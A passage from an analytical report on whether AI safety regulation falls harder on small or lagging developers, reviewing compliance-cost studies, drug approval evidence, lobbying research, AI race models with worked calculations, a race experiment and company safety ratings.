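Demirer and colleagues measured only variable costs, so their estimate leaves out the salary of a data protection officer and other costs that do not change with the amount of data. They also excluded multinationals, which include most of the largest companies. They cite surveys in which the total cost of compliance was $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If those figures are right, a large company paid about 41 times as much, so compliance took a smaller share of its revenue only if it had more than 41 times the revenue. That is entirely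 possible, but if every company paid the same amount, any company with more revenue would spend a smaller share of it on compliance.

### Drug approval

Drug regulation is the closest older parallel to mandatory safety testing for AI, because a drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938.

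Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected the research productivity of American drug companies. He used British trends to separate the FDA's influence from other causes, such as scientists running out of easy discoveries. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest apparently benefited overall, because they gained sales as competition weakened. If so, an industry-wide average would mix heavy losses with gains and describe neither group well.

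Thomas measured size by research spending, so his result is more relevant to an AI developer's budget than to its revenue. His comparison assumes that British and American companies would otherwise have fared alike. Britain introduced its own, milder drug safety reviews in the 1960s, so the FDA's full effect could have been larger than the difference between the two countries.

Testing can take the same share of a small drug company's research budget as a large one's, because a company with fifty times the budget can develop about fifty times as many drugs. One likely reason the cost still hurts small companies more is that they have fewer drugs to spread the risk across. If each drug had a one-in-three chance of passing (an invented figure), a company with one drug would have a 67% chance of ending up with nothing to sell, while a company with ten would have a less than 2% chance. A small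 AI developer with one model has the same problem if a test delays or blocks its release. Testing may also take a larger share of its budget, because large AI developers release only a few more models than small ones.

Large drug companies also got faster approvals. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Two factors mattered most, and together they account for as much as 70% of the advantage. The FDA knew the large companies well from their earlier applications, and it worked faster on the first drugs for a disease because patients were pressing for a treatment. Established companies can therefore get faster approvals from an honest regulator, without favouritism or lobbying. Regular contact between a leading AI developer and its evaluators could have the same effect.

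More recent evidence makes Thomas's result look less permanent. FREOPP's *No Contest*, a think-tank study of 428 FDA approvals and the finances of more than 4,000 drug companies, found that valuable new drugs now come most often from unprofitable start-ups with little revenue. FREOPP was arguing against high drug prices and did not test how FDA rules affect small companies. Still, start-ups have evidently found ways to cope with expensive mandatory tests. Investors can pay for a trial before a start-up has any revenue, and a large company with its own trials department can buy or license the drug. Either way, a drug start-up may survive as a source of inventions without ever becoming an independent competitor, and some small AI developers could end up in the same position.

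### Middle-sized companies and legal thresholds

Studies of a single law do not show whether small companies bear the heaviest burden from regulation as a whole. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tried to measure the total burden. They took official descriptions of 19,636 work tasks, such as preparing a report for a government agency, and judged how closely each task related to regulation. They used these judgments to estimate how much of each occupation's work is compliance, then combined the estimates with government data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

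The average company spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the strictest definition, and 3.33% under a broad definition that includes tax work.

The burden peaked at middle-sized companies, those with about 500 employees. The share of wages they spent on compliance was 47% higher than at the smallest companies and 18% higher than at the largest, so the smallest companies had the lightest burden on this measure. The pattern held when Trebbi and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and when they added the cost of equipment. It also appeared in 14 million job advertisements, where middle-sized employers asked for more compliance skills than other employers did for the same occupation.

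Trebbi and colleagues found evidence that both exemptions and specialization affect how the burden varies with company size. Many American rules exempt small companies or impose lighter requirements on them, so the burden grows as a company loses its exemptions. Companies with more than about 500 employees save money by giving the work to specialists. The researchers found no sign that lighter enforcement explains the low figures for small companies. American practice suggests that exemptions can more than offset the disadvantage of being small, but shift it to companies that have just outgrown them.

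The study may understate the burden on small companies. It counts regular work by a company's own staff but leaves out the initial cost of learning the rules and the fees of outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a company too small to employ a lawyer presumably depends on them more. The data also cover only existing companies, so they omit founders who gave up because of the cost of permits.

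A company with low compliance costs can still lose from regulation. The finance scholar Shikhar Singla found that rising regulatory costs lowered small firms' sales, employment and profitability and raised those of large firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *More regulation yields more profits for large firms while crushing small ones*. This is compatible with what Trebbi and colleagues found, because a large company can spend a bigger share of its wages on compliance than a small one and still gain if the rules weaken its competitors enough.

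Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt small firms from privacy rules where they can. But an exemption, like the revenue thresholds in AI laws, gives some companies a reason to stay small.

Many French labour laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this threshold to study the effect of such rules. Trebbi and colleagues cite the paper as part of a well-documented pattern, especially in Europe, of too many companies below the efficient size and too few middle-sized ones. A company that stops at 49 employees loses the business it chose not to do, and productive companies lose the most because they had the most room to grow. This loss is easy to miss because the company has no compliance cost to report.

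A legal threshold meant to help small companies can discourage them from growing. This should matter less in AI, where few developers could stop growing to avoid an audit without seriously harming their business.

### Which companies lobby for regulation

If fixed compliance costs favour large companies, those companies should be more willing to ask for rules. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) tested this in *Lobbying for Regulations*, using more than 20,000 reports of lobbying by American companies. The reports date from 1999 to 2020, according to Klement's summary for investors, *Companies don't always oppose regulation*.

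American companies have to disclose what they lobbied about, but they rarely state plainly which side they took. A search for the word "support" would misread a company that "supports" a resolution to block an environmental rule as favoring regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger classified a sample of disclosures by hand, then trained an algorithm on it to classify the rest. The algorithm was right 86–87% of the time.

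Klement notes that about two-thirds of the reports with a clear position supported regulation. Larger companies supported it more often. Macedoni and Weinberger found that a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to favour strict rules than one at the 25th percentile. The difference was greatest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed.

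Their explanation resembles the earlier one about raising rivals' costs, but here all companies face the same rule and differ in size. Take a market in which every company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales before fixed costs, and a new rule costs each of them $2 million a year. Companies with 5% of the market's sales can't afford it and close. Their customers move to the remaining companies in proportion to size, which raises everyone's sales by about 5.3%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

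| Yearly sales before the rule | Extra profit from new customers | Cost of the rule | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | −$1.5 million |
| $190 million | $2 million | $2 million | About zero |
| $1 billion | $10.5 million | $2 million | +$8.5 million |

A company's gain from the rule grows with its sales while the cost stays the same, so the largest company has a good reason to lobby for it. If the rule instead raised every company's cost per unit by 2%, all prices in the model would rise together and no company would win customers from another, so none would have a reason to ask for the rule.

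The study compares companies listed on the stock exchange, so even its "smaller" companies are fairly large. Many of the reports gave no clear position on regulation. Large companies might also support regulation because they want to influence its details, advertise the quality of their products or protect their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger found that each of these motives was sometimes associated with greater support, but none explained the link between company size and support. They also found that more small companies closed in industries where regulation increased, though they accept that this does not prove regulation caused the closures.

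Some large companies did oppose rules. Among companies of equal size, those with heavy debt and specialised equipment were more likely to oppose stricter regulation, probably because a new standard could force them to rebuild what they had already paid for. Companies whose main assets were intangible, such as intellectual property, could adapt more easily. AI developers' models and methods are intangible, but their data centres cost billions, and a rule limiting the use of computing power would hurt a developer that had borrowed to buy it.

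Macedoni and Weinberger use the example of a 2009 American law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, while smaller rivals such as R.J. Reynolds opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law's testing and advertising rules may well have helped Philip Morris, but its value depends on how much of the harm from cigarettes it prevented, regardless of who supported it. Macedoni and Weinberger's work does not justify treating a large AI developer's support for a rule as proof that the rule exists only to keep competitors out, as critics of AI regulation sometimes do.

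Suppose a safety rule prevents $5 billion of harm to the public, costs companies $1 billion and shifts $300 million in profit from small companies to large ones. The large companies will lobby for it to gain the $300 million. The rule is still worth having because it prevents more harm than it costs, and the large companies' position on it doesn't change that. The shift in profit is a reason to look for a design with lower fixed costs that prevents the same harm.

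Support from large companies can be a sign that a rule is too strict. In a model from a 2024 draft by Macedoni and Weinberger, regulation reduces a harm that customers ignore when they buy. A government that cares especially about large companies' profits may reduce that harm further than one that cares only about consumers. So a rule can address a real danger and still be too strict. To find out whether it is, someone has to estimate the danger and the cost of the rule, which can't be inferred from who supports it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is likewise weak evidence of whether California needed the law.

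### What carries over to AI

The general mechanism should carry over to AI, but the sizes of the effects probably will not. An average over hundreds of thousands of companies cannot predict what will happen to any one of the few leading AI developers. The closure of a single developer would also matter much more than the closure of a small cigarette maker or advertising supplier, because in a market with four serious competitors it would remove a quarter of them.

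AI developers also spend an unusual amount on computing, which accounted for 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. As with data storage under the GDPR, a large rise in the price of one small component therefore has little effect on total costs. If safety work were 5% of a developer's costs and a new law made it 25% more expensive, total costs would rise by 1.25%. A company that can't afford this could hardly afford to train a frontier model, so the price of chips should keep out far more competitors than the cost of compliance. However, in Macedoni and Weinberger's model, large companies gain most from new rules in concentrated industries with high fixed costs, and frontier AI is extreme in both respects.

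Because AI models are replaced quickly, the cost of testing each one is spread over less time than in industries whose products sell for longer. If a drug passes a $100 million trial and sells for ten years, the trial costs $10 million per year of sales. If a developer spent the same amount testing an AI model and replaced it after six months, the tests would cost $200 million per year of sales, twenty times as much. These amounts are invented, and testing a model normally costs far less than a drug trial. Frey and Presidente's finding that the cost of the GDPR faded within about a year gives some reason to expect the same for one-time work, such as writing a safety framework, but not for tests that a developer has to repeat for every release.

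Rapid change also makes the effects of an AI law harder to study. Demirer and colleagues compared Europe and America for almost two years after the GDPR took effect. Leading AI developers replace their models several times in that period, so it would be difficult to separate the effect of a law from that of a competitor's new model.

The benefits of regulation may differ between industries even more than the costs do. A dangerous drug mainly harms the patients who take it, so a company that sells one risks losing its customers. If someone uses an AI model in a cyberattack, the victims may not be the developer's customers. Customers then have less reason to pay for safety, which strengthens the case for a rule. Such a rule could be hardest on small companies and still prevent far more harm than it costs. The cost studies here can't settle whether it would be worthwhile, because Demirer, Frey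 and Trebbi and their colleagues all left the benefits of regulation out of their calculations.

These studies are also almost entirely about size. They rank companies by sales, employees, assets or research spending, so they would count a huge company with a weak AI division as large. They give no reason to expect that a safety law would hurt such a company because its models are behind. The closest evidence on lag comes from drug approvals, where the FDA moved faster on the first drugs for a disease than on later ones. With AI the order may well be reversed, so that the leading developer waits longest. Nobody is waiting for a dangerous new capability as patients wait for a treatment, so a regulator would probably take the most time over the first model that has it and approve similar models faster once it knew what to look for.

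## Race models that give every developer the same safety cost

A *race model* is a mathematical model of developers that compete to be first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. These models have winners and losers, and often a leader and a follower, but hardly ever a large company and a small one, which is the opposite of the gap in the studies of older industries. The best-known race models also assume that safety costs every developer the same, so they can't show what happens when it costs one developer more. Changing that assumption takes only a little algebra, and the results don't always fit the fixed-cost argument.

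### Safety as lost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the simple model that most later ones cite. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Safety slows teams down but requires no spending, and full safety lowers every team's score by exactly one point.

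The winner's safety level depends on its lead and on how much the teams dislike losing, called *enmity*. An enmity of 0 means a team doesn't care who wins, while 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For example, two teams might know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5, with one leading by 0.3 points. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it only by going below 0.3, so winning is worth at most 0.3 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to undercut. It would have a reason if the leader chose a higher safety level. In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

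Raising the safety cost for every team makes this race more dangerous. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance would be 75% if full safety lowered a team's score by two points instead of one.

Armstrong and colleagues list some possible refinements, including unequal enmity, but not unequal safety costs. In this model, safety costs that fall harder on the laggard make the outcome safer. If full safety takes 1.2 points from the leader and 1 from the follower in the first example, the winner's safety falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. If those costs are swapped, it rises to 0.75. A follower that loses more speed for each bit of safety can win only by being more reckless, and at that level of risk it would often rather lose, so the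 leader can be more careful.

That result assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the follower's safety doesn't matter, and that the follower prefers a rival's success to a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the follower's safety cost has no effect.

The model also can't distinguish small developers from lagging ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology given its talent, money and other resources. A rich company with poor researchers can therefore have the same capability as a poor company with good ones, and the model treats them identically.

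### Safety bought with computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models safety as something developers pay for. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning but may make its system harder to keep safe. The parameter θ measures how much harder. If performance rises by 1%, safety falls by θ% unless the developer spends more on safety.

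Cheaper chips can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. In one example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. Doubling both budgets raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19% if θ is 0.5, but lowers them by 16% if θ is 1.5. When developers are identical, more expensive chips improve safety only if θ is above 1.

Jensen and colleagues also let developers differ in how well they turn computing power into performance, and asked which of them a government should subsidise. If θ is low, subsidising the less productive developer is usually better, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners. If θ is high, subsidising the more productive one is better, because a larger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ in one simulation, giving no subsidy was best. A large enough subsidy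 to a single developer always brought the risk close to zero, because its rivals could no longer compete. These results are patterns across many computer runs, not mathematical proofs.

Unlike a grant for safety testing, the subsidies in the model lower the price of all computing power, so a developer can spend the saving on performance. Developers pay that price on every unit they buy, so it is not a fixed cost. If each developer had to pay an extra $60 million whatever it did, none of its choices in the model would change, because developers can't leave the race. Jensen and colleagues suggest adding entry and exit in later work. Without that addition, the model can't show whether a fixed safety cost drives any developer out.

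### A cost in every round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to modelling safety as a bill that developers pay. Two companies race over W rounds, and each is either safe or unsafe. A safe company pays c in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe company pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1. In each round they share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe company has a probability p of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out all its gains.

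The table gives a company's average payoff per round. It leaves out the chance that someone discovers a company's unsafe behaviour, which the paper includes.

| This company | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Unsafe | p × [sB/W + sb/(s+1)] | p × [sB/2W + b/2] |

Two safe companies split both the prize and the market. When a safe company competes with an unsafe one, the unsafe company gets the whole prize and the safe one keeps only a small share of the market. The unsafe company also finishes early, so its prize per round is sB/W instead of B/W.

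A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe can add up each row and compare the totals. It prefers safety when

B/2W + b/2 + b/(s+1) − 2c > p × [3sB/2W + sb/(s+1) + b/2]

Han and colleagues derive the same condition from a different model, in which companies in a large population copy those that are doing well. They ask whether safe or unsafe behaviour spreads more easily.

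If the prize per round is far larger than b and c, safety is the better choice for a company only when the disaster risk, 1 − p, is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe companies are 50% faster (s = 1.5), that threshold is about 0.78. The companies would earn more if all of them were safe once the risk passes 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33, so between 0.33 and 0.78 their individual choices leave them all worse off. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in that range. Below 0.33, they conclude that unsafe development is better for social welfare, but they measure welfare by the companies' average payoffs, which leaves out harm to the public.

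Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, kept the safety cost equal but varied how many rivals each company competes with. Unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions in networks where a few companies have many connections and most have few, but it hardly changed in a regular grid, where every company has the same number of neighbours. Every safe company had a cost of c = 1 in each race, so a company with twenty rivals had a total cost of 20. If one safety programme could serve all twenty races, the cost would be 0.05 per race, and well-connected companies would have the advantage of size that the fixed-cost argument describes.

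*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests how AI models play the game, also assigns every safe company the same safety cost, c. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies this kind of race in the laboratory.

### Giving developers different costs

None of these papers applies the condition above to developers with different safety costs, but doing so only requires giving each developer its own value of c. The figures below use Han and colleagues' usual values for market benefit (b = 4) and speed (s = 1.5). They are new calculations from the formula in that paper, not results they reported.

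| Prize per round, B/W | Safety cost per round, c | Safety bill over the race, as share of the prize | Developer prefers safety above a disaster risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.775 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.854 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.755 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.903 |

For the first row, the left side of the condition is 50 + 2 + 1.6 − 2 = 51.6, and the bracket on the right is 225 + 2.4 + 2 = 229.4. Safety wins if p is below 51.6/229.4, or 0.225, so the disaster risk must be above 0.775.

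A tenfold difference in cost moves the threshold by only 0.08 with the large prize, while a threefold difference moves it by 0.15 with the smaller one. Each extra unit of cost moves the threshold more than eight times as far in the race with the smaller prize, because there is much less reward to offset it. If there were no prize, only the market benefit, a rise in c from 1 to 1.5 would lift the threshold from 0.64 to 0.86, and at 1.8 no disaster risk would be high enough to make safety worthwhile.

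The higher cost can also represent a small developer that has the ordinary safety cost but stands to gain less, which is the fixed-cost claim in the terms of a race model. Multiplying b, B and c by the same number doesn't change the condition, so a developer with c = 10 behaves exactly like one with c = 1 that stands to gain a tenth as much from both the market and the prize.

Unequal costs lead to different behaviour only if the disaster risk falls between the two thresholds. In the race with the large prize, both developers are unsafe at a risk of 0.7 and both are safe at 0.9. At 0.8, only the developer with low costs is safe. If the risk is outside that narrow band, exempting or subsidising the developer with high costs wouldn't change what either does.

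Even making safety free would achieve little in that race. With c = 0, the threshold is still 0.766, because a safe company still gives up speed. A subsidy works better when the prize is small. With B/W = 10, paying two-thirds of the safety cost for the developer with c = 3 would lower its threshold from 0.903 to 0.755. Unequal compliance costs are therefore less of a concern if AI is close to a winner-takes-all race than if developers face years of ordinary competition for customers. R Street's warning about small firms makes most sense in the second case.

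These numbers show which way costs push and when they matter. They can't predict what an actual developer will do, partly because nobody has measured b, B, s or the risk of disaster for one. Some of the model's other assumptions matter more than c:

- **The rival's behaviour.** With B/W = 100 and c = 1, a developer that is certain its rival will be safe prefers safety above a risk of 0.67. If it is certain that its rival will be unsafe, the threshold is 0.99.
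- **A winner that takes everything.** An unsafe company wins the whole prize even if it is only slightly faster. If s were barely above 1, the threshold in the first row would still be 0.66.
- **Payoffs per round.** Han and colleagues average over rounds, so a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for half as much again. That makes sense if the winner can start another race straight away. Counting the prize once would lower the threshold in the limiting case from 0.78 to 0.67.

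The developers also start level, so the exercise covers unequal costs but not falling behind. They also have unlimited credit. A developer with c = 10 that races another safe company loses 8 in every round, or 800 over 100 rounds, before it collects its half of the prize. A small company might run out of money long before then. Finally, the derivation based on imitation assumes that companies are alike. A small company that copied a large one could be copying a choice that is profitable only for the large one. With unequal costs, the condition therefore describes a single developer's best choice, not how behaviour would spread through an industry.

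### Only avoidable costs change the choice

The cost c affects the decision because an unsafe company doesn't pay it. If both companies had to pay c whatever they did, it would appear in both rows of the payoff table and cancel out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases its argument on this kind of cancellation. Tan contrasts ordinary research models, where safety testing is a fixed cost or a temporary delay, with a race in which longer safety research makes the finished AI more likely to be safe. The first player to deploy pays an investment cost and takes most or all of the value. A disaster hurts both players equally, so its size doesn't affect whether a player would rather lead or follow.

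In an invented example, deployment has a 50% chance of success, the investment costs $10 billion and the loser gets nothing. Each player would rather deploy first once the technology is worth more than $20 billion. If a disaster costs each of them $100 billion, deploying is worth the risk only above $120 billion. Between $20 billion and $120 billion, they race even though they expect a net loss. Doubling the cost of a disaster leaves the $20 billion threshold unchanged, while doubling the investment cost raises it to $40 billion. Tan calls the investment cost "sunk", but the follower never pays it. The cost matters because a player can still avoid it until they deploy.

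The same cost can increase or reduce safety, depending on whether a firm can avoid it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models safety as stopping development. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each further advance risks a disaster that ends all profits for both. A firm that stops can't restart. It keeps earning from what it has built, though its rival may erode those profits by continuing. The cost of safety is the profit the firm gives up by stopping.

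If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology always ends up between the level where a monopolist would stop and the higher level where a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would not advance. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, they may race until a disaster happens, because neither gains enough by stopping first.

Both firms have the same profit function, with no separate safety cost. Adding one to a simple version of the stopping decision shows why the details of that cost matter. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a month, and another month of development would permanently add $2 million a month. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the extra income is worth $200 million and the whole business $10 billion. If its rival's technology stays fixed, the firm should continue as long as the risk of disaster that month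 is below 2%.

If the firm also has a safety cost of $60 million a month for testing new models, it saves that money by stopping development. Another month of development is then worth only $140 million, so the firm should stop once the risk reaches 1.4%. If the $60 million instead pays for security that the firm needs as long as it sells anything, stopping development saves nothing. The business is then worth only $4 billion, while the gain from another month is still $200 million. The firm has less to lose, so it should continue until the risk reaches 5%.

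Both bills take 60% of the firm's income, but one makes the firm more cautious and the other makes it less cautious. Either effect would be stronger for a smaller firm with the same bill. Whether fixed costs lead small developers to race therefore depends on the kind of cost. By this reasoning, if a law requires testing only for new models, it should discourage a struggling developer from training another one.

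### How much safety, or whether to do any

A fixed cost affects a different decision from how much safety to buy, which is what most people have in mind when they say that expensive safety leads to less of it. Suppose a developer can buy testing at $4 million a unit. The first units prevent costly failures, and later units find fewer problems. To use invented figures, x units are worth 20x − x² million dollars to the developer. It gains the most by buying 8 units, the point at which a little more testing would be worth no more than it costs. Those 8 units are worth $96 million and cost $32 million, a gain of $64 million.

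If the developer first has to spend $10 million on a testing team, 8 units is still the best amount, but the gain falls to $54 million. If the team costs $60 million, the best amount is still 8 and the gain is $4 million. At $70 million, the developer would lose $6 million by testing, so it does none. The fixed cost therefore leads it to choose either 8 units or none, while raising the price per unit to $8 million lowers the best amount to 6.

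If fixed costs were the problem, small developers would either run a proper safety programme or have hardly any, whereas high variable costs would lead many of them to run limited programmes. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, safety has no fixed cost, so companies make small adjustments to how much safety they add.

A developer can also choose how much to spend on a fixed cost, and that choice depends on the developer's scale. An appendix to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives each firm its own safety-related cost per unit sold, part of which falls as the firm invests. The cost of a given investment doesn't depend on sales, but the total saving rises with them, so firms that sell more invest more. For one setting of the formula, a firm with a quarter of another's sales but otherwise similar costs would invest at most half as much. The model is of a market, not a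 race, but it shows that economists can drop the assumption of equal costs fairly easily.

### Comply, evade or leave

In the race models, a developer chooses between being safe and unsafe. Under a legal duty, it can comply, break the law and risk a penalty, or stop making the AI models that the law covers. Han and colleagues' model leaves out the last option, but adding it would change nothing. An unsafe company would never choose to leave, because a disaster can at most wipe out its gains and so its payoff never falls below zero. Enforcement in the model is also weak. A company caught being unsafe loses that round's market benefit but can still win the prize, so the chance of detection doesn't matter when the prize is large enough.

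In the following example, which uses invented figures, the law requires a safety programme that costs $60 million a year. Before paying for it, a large developer makes $5 billion a year in profit and a small one makes $40 million. A developer that evades the law has a 50% chance of being fined, and the fine is $200 million under strong enforcement and $50 million under weak enforcement.

| Choice | Large developer's expected profit | Small developer's expected profit |
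|---|---|---|
| Comply | $4,940 million | −$20 million |
| Evade, strong enforcement | $4,900 million | −$60 million |
| Evade, weak enforcement | $4,975 million | $15 million |
| Leave | $0 | $0 |

If enforcement is strong, the large developer complies and the small one leaves because it can't afford to stay. If enforcement is weak, both evade. Size doesn't affect the choice between complying and evading, because both developers compare the same $60 million with the same expected fine.

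Two features of real penalties break that symmetry, and both make small developers more likely to evade. A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. If the small developer would go bankrupt when caught, evasion gives it an even chance of keeping $40 million, which is better than leaving with nothing. Fines may also rise with a company's size. An expected fine of 2% of profit would cost the large developer $100 million, so it would comply, while the small one would risk only $800,000 by skipping a $60 million programme. Lower fines for small companies, which the EU's AI Act provides, are easier to justify if complying also costs those companies less.

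Money already spent, by contrast, gives a developer more reason to stay and comply. If the small developer has paid $45 million of this year's $60 million and can't get it back, it can avoid only the remaining $15 million. From that point, complying earns it $25 million, which is better than leaving or evading under either kind of enforcement. The same programme could therefore have kept the company out of the market a year earlier but give it no reason to leave now. A law whose costs come mostly at the start should deter new developers more than it drives out existing ones. With yearly audits and tests for each release, existing developers must repeatedly decide whether to comply, evade or leave.

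A lagging developer may earn much more than zero after leaving the race, because it can build products on someone else's better model. For example, a big company's weak AI division might make $300 million a year before paying for the $60 million safety programme, or $280 million by licensing the leader's model. Complying would leave it with $240 million, so it should stop developing its own models. The company can afford the programme, but its own models earn only $20 million more than licensing would, which doesn't cover the programme's cost.

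## Whether lagging developers do less safety work

The race models calculate what a developer would do if it weighed costs and risks exactly as their equations specify. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment that put people in a similar race and recorded their choices. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in their main analysis.

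### A race between two players

Each participant played the part of a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. They also earned a few points in every round:

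| This player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who chooses Safe therefore gives up 1.4 points a round whatever the rival does, or 12.6 points over the expected nine rounds. This loss was the same for everyone, and no player had a bigger budget or market than another. The experiment can show how being ahead or behind affects people's choices, but not how fixed costs or company size affect them.

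Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% risk. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer the setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But the two groups behaved almost identically, choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it disappears in regressions that account for participants' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, as 69% of players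 in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The rival's last move affected players' choices most. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. That increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

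The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no tendency for trailing players to be less safe.

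Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included many people who liked that option from the start. The regressions can't fully separate these players' habits from the effect of their position, and the researchers accept that the estimates don't show cause and effect. An experiment that randomly gave one player a head start would answer the question far better.

The rules also gave trailing players an unusual reason to take risks. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose gave up 1.4 points a round by choosing Safe and got no protection in return. A lagging AI developer, however, can cause an accident and suffer the consequences without winning the race.

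### How outsiders rate the companies

Company records involve real budgets and real models, but nobody randomly assigned the companies to lead or lag. The most detailed recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and it helped to fund the experiment. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, each covering only the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

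The table gives the overall scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4, and the grades for two of the areas. The position column roughly classifies each company by its AI budget and the strength of its models.

| Developer | Position | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Leading | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Leading | 2.01 | C+ | C |
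| Meta | Large and lagging | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | Smaller and lagging | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Large and lagging | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | Large and lagging | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | Smaller and lagging | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Smaller and lagging | 0.33 | F | F |

The three leading developers average 2.32, the three large lagging ones 0.95 and the three smaller lagging ones 0.56. Among these companies, the gap between leading and lagging developers is more than three times the gap between large and smaller laggards. With three companies in each group, one unusual company can change an average substantially. The index also has no small developer that leads in a niche, because the institute chose companies mainly by how well their general-purpose models ranked.

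The same divide appeared half a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In both editions, every company outside the top three got an F for its plans to control extremely capable AI. The top three did little better, and none scored above a D+.

A second rating covers only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a much smaller developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute borrowed its framework indicators from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and her colleagues work.

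They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of each of its peers. Those practices are all in public documents, so any developer could copy the text almost for free, though keeping the promises in it costs much more. Most companies score far below 54%, which suggests that the cost of working out what to promise isn't what holds them back.

### Tests, frameworks and outside checks

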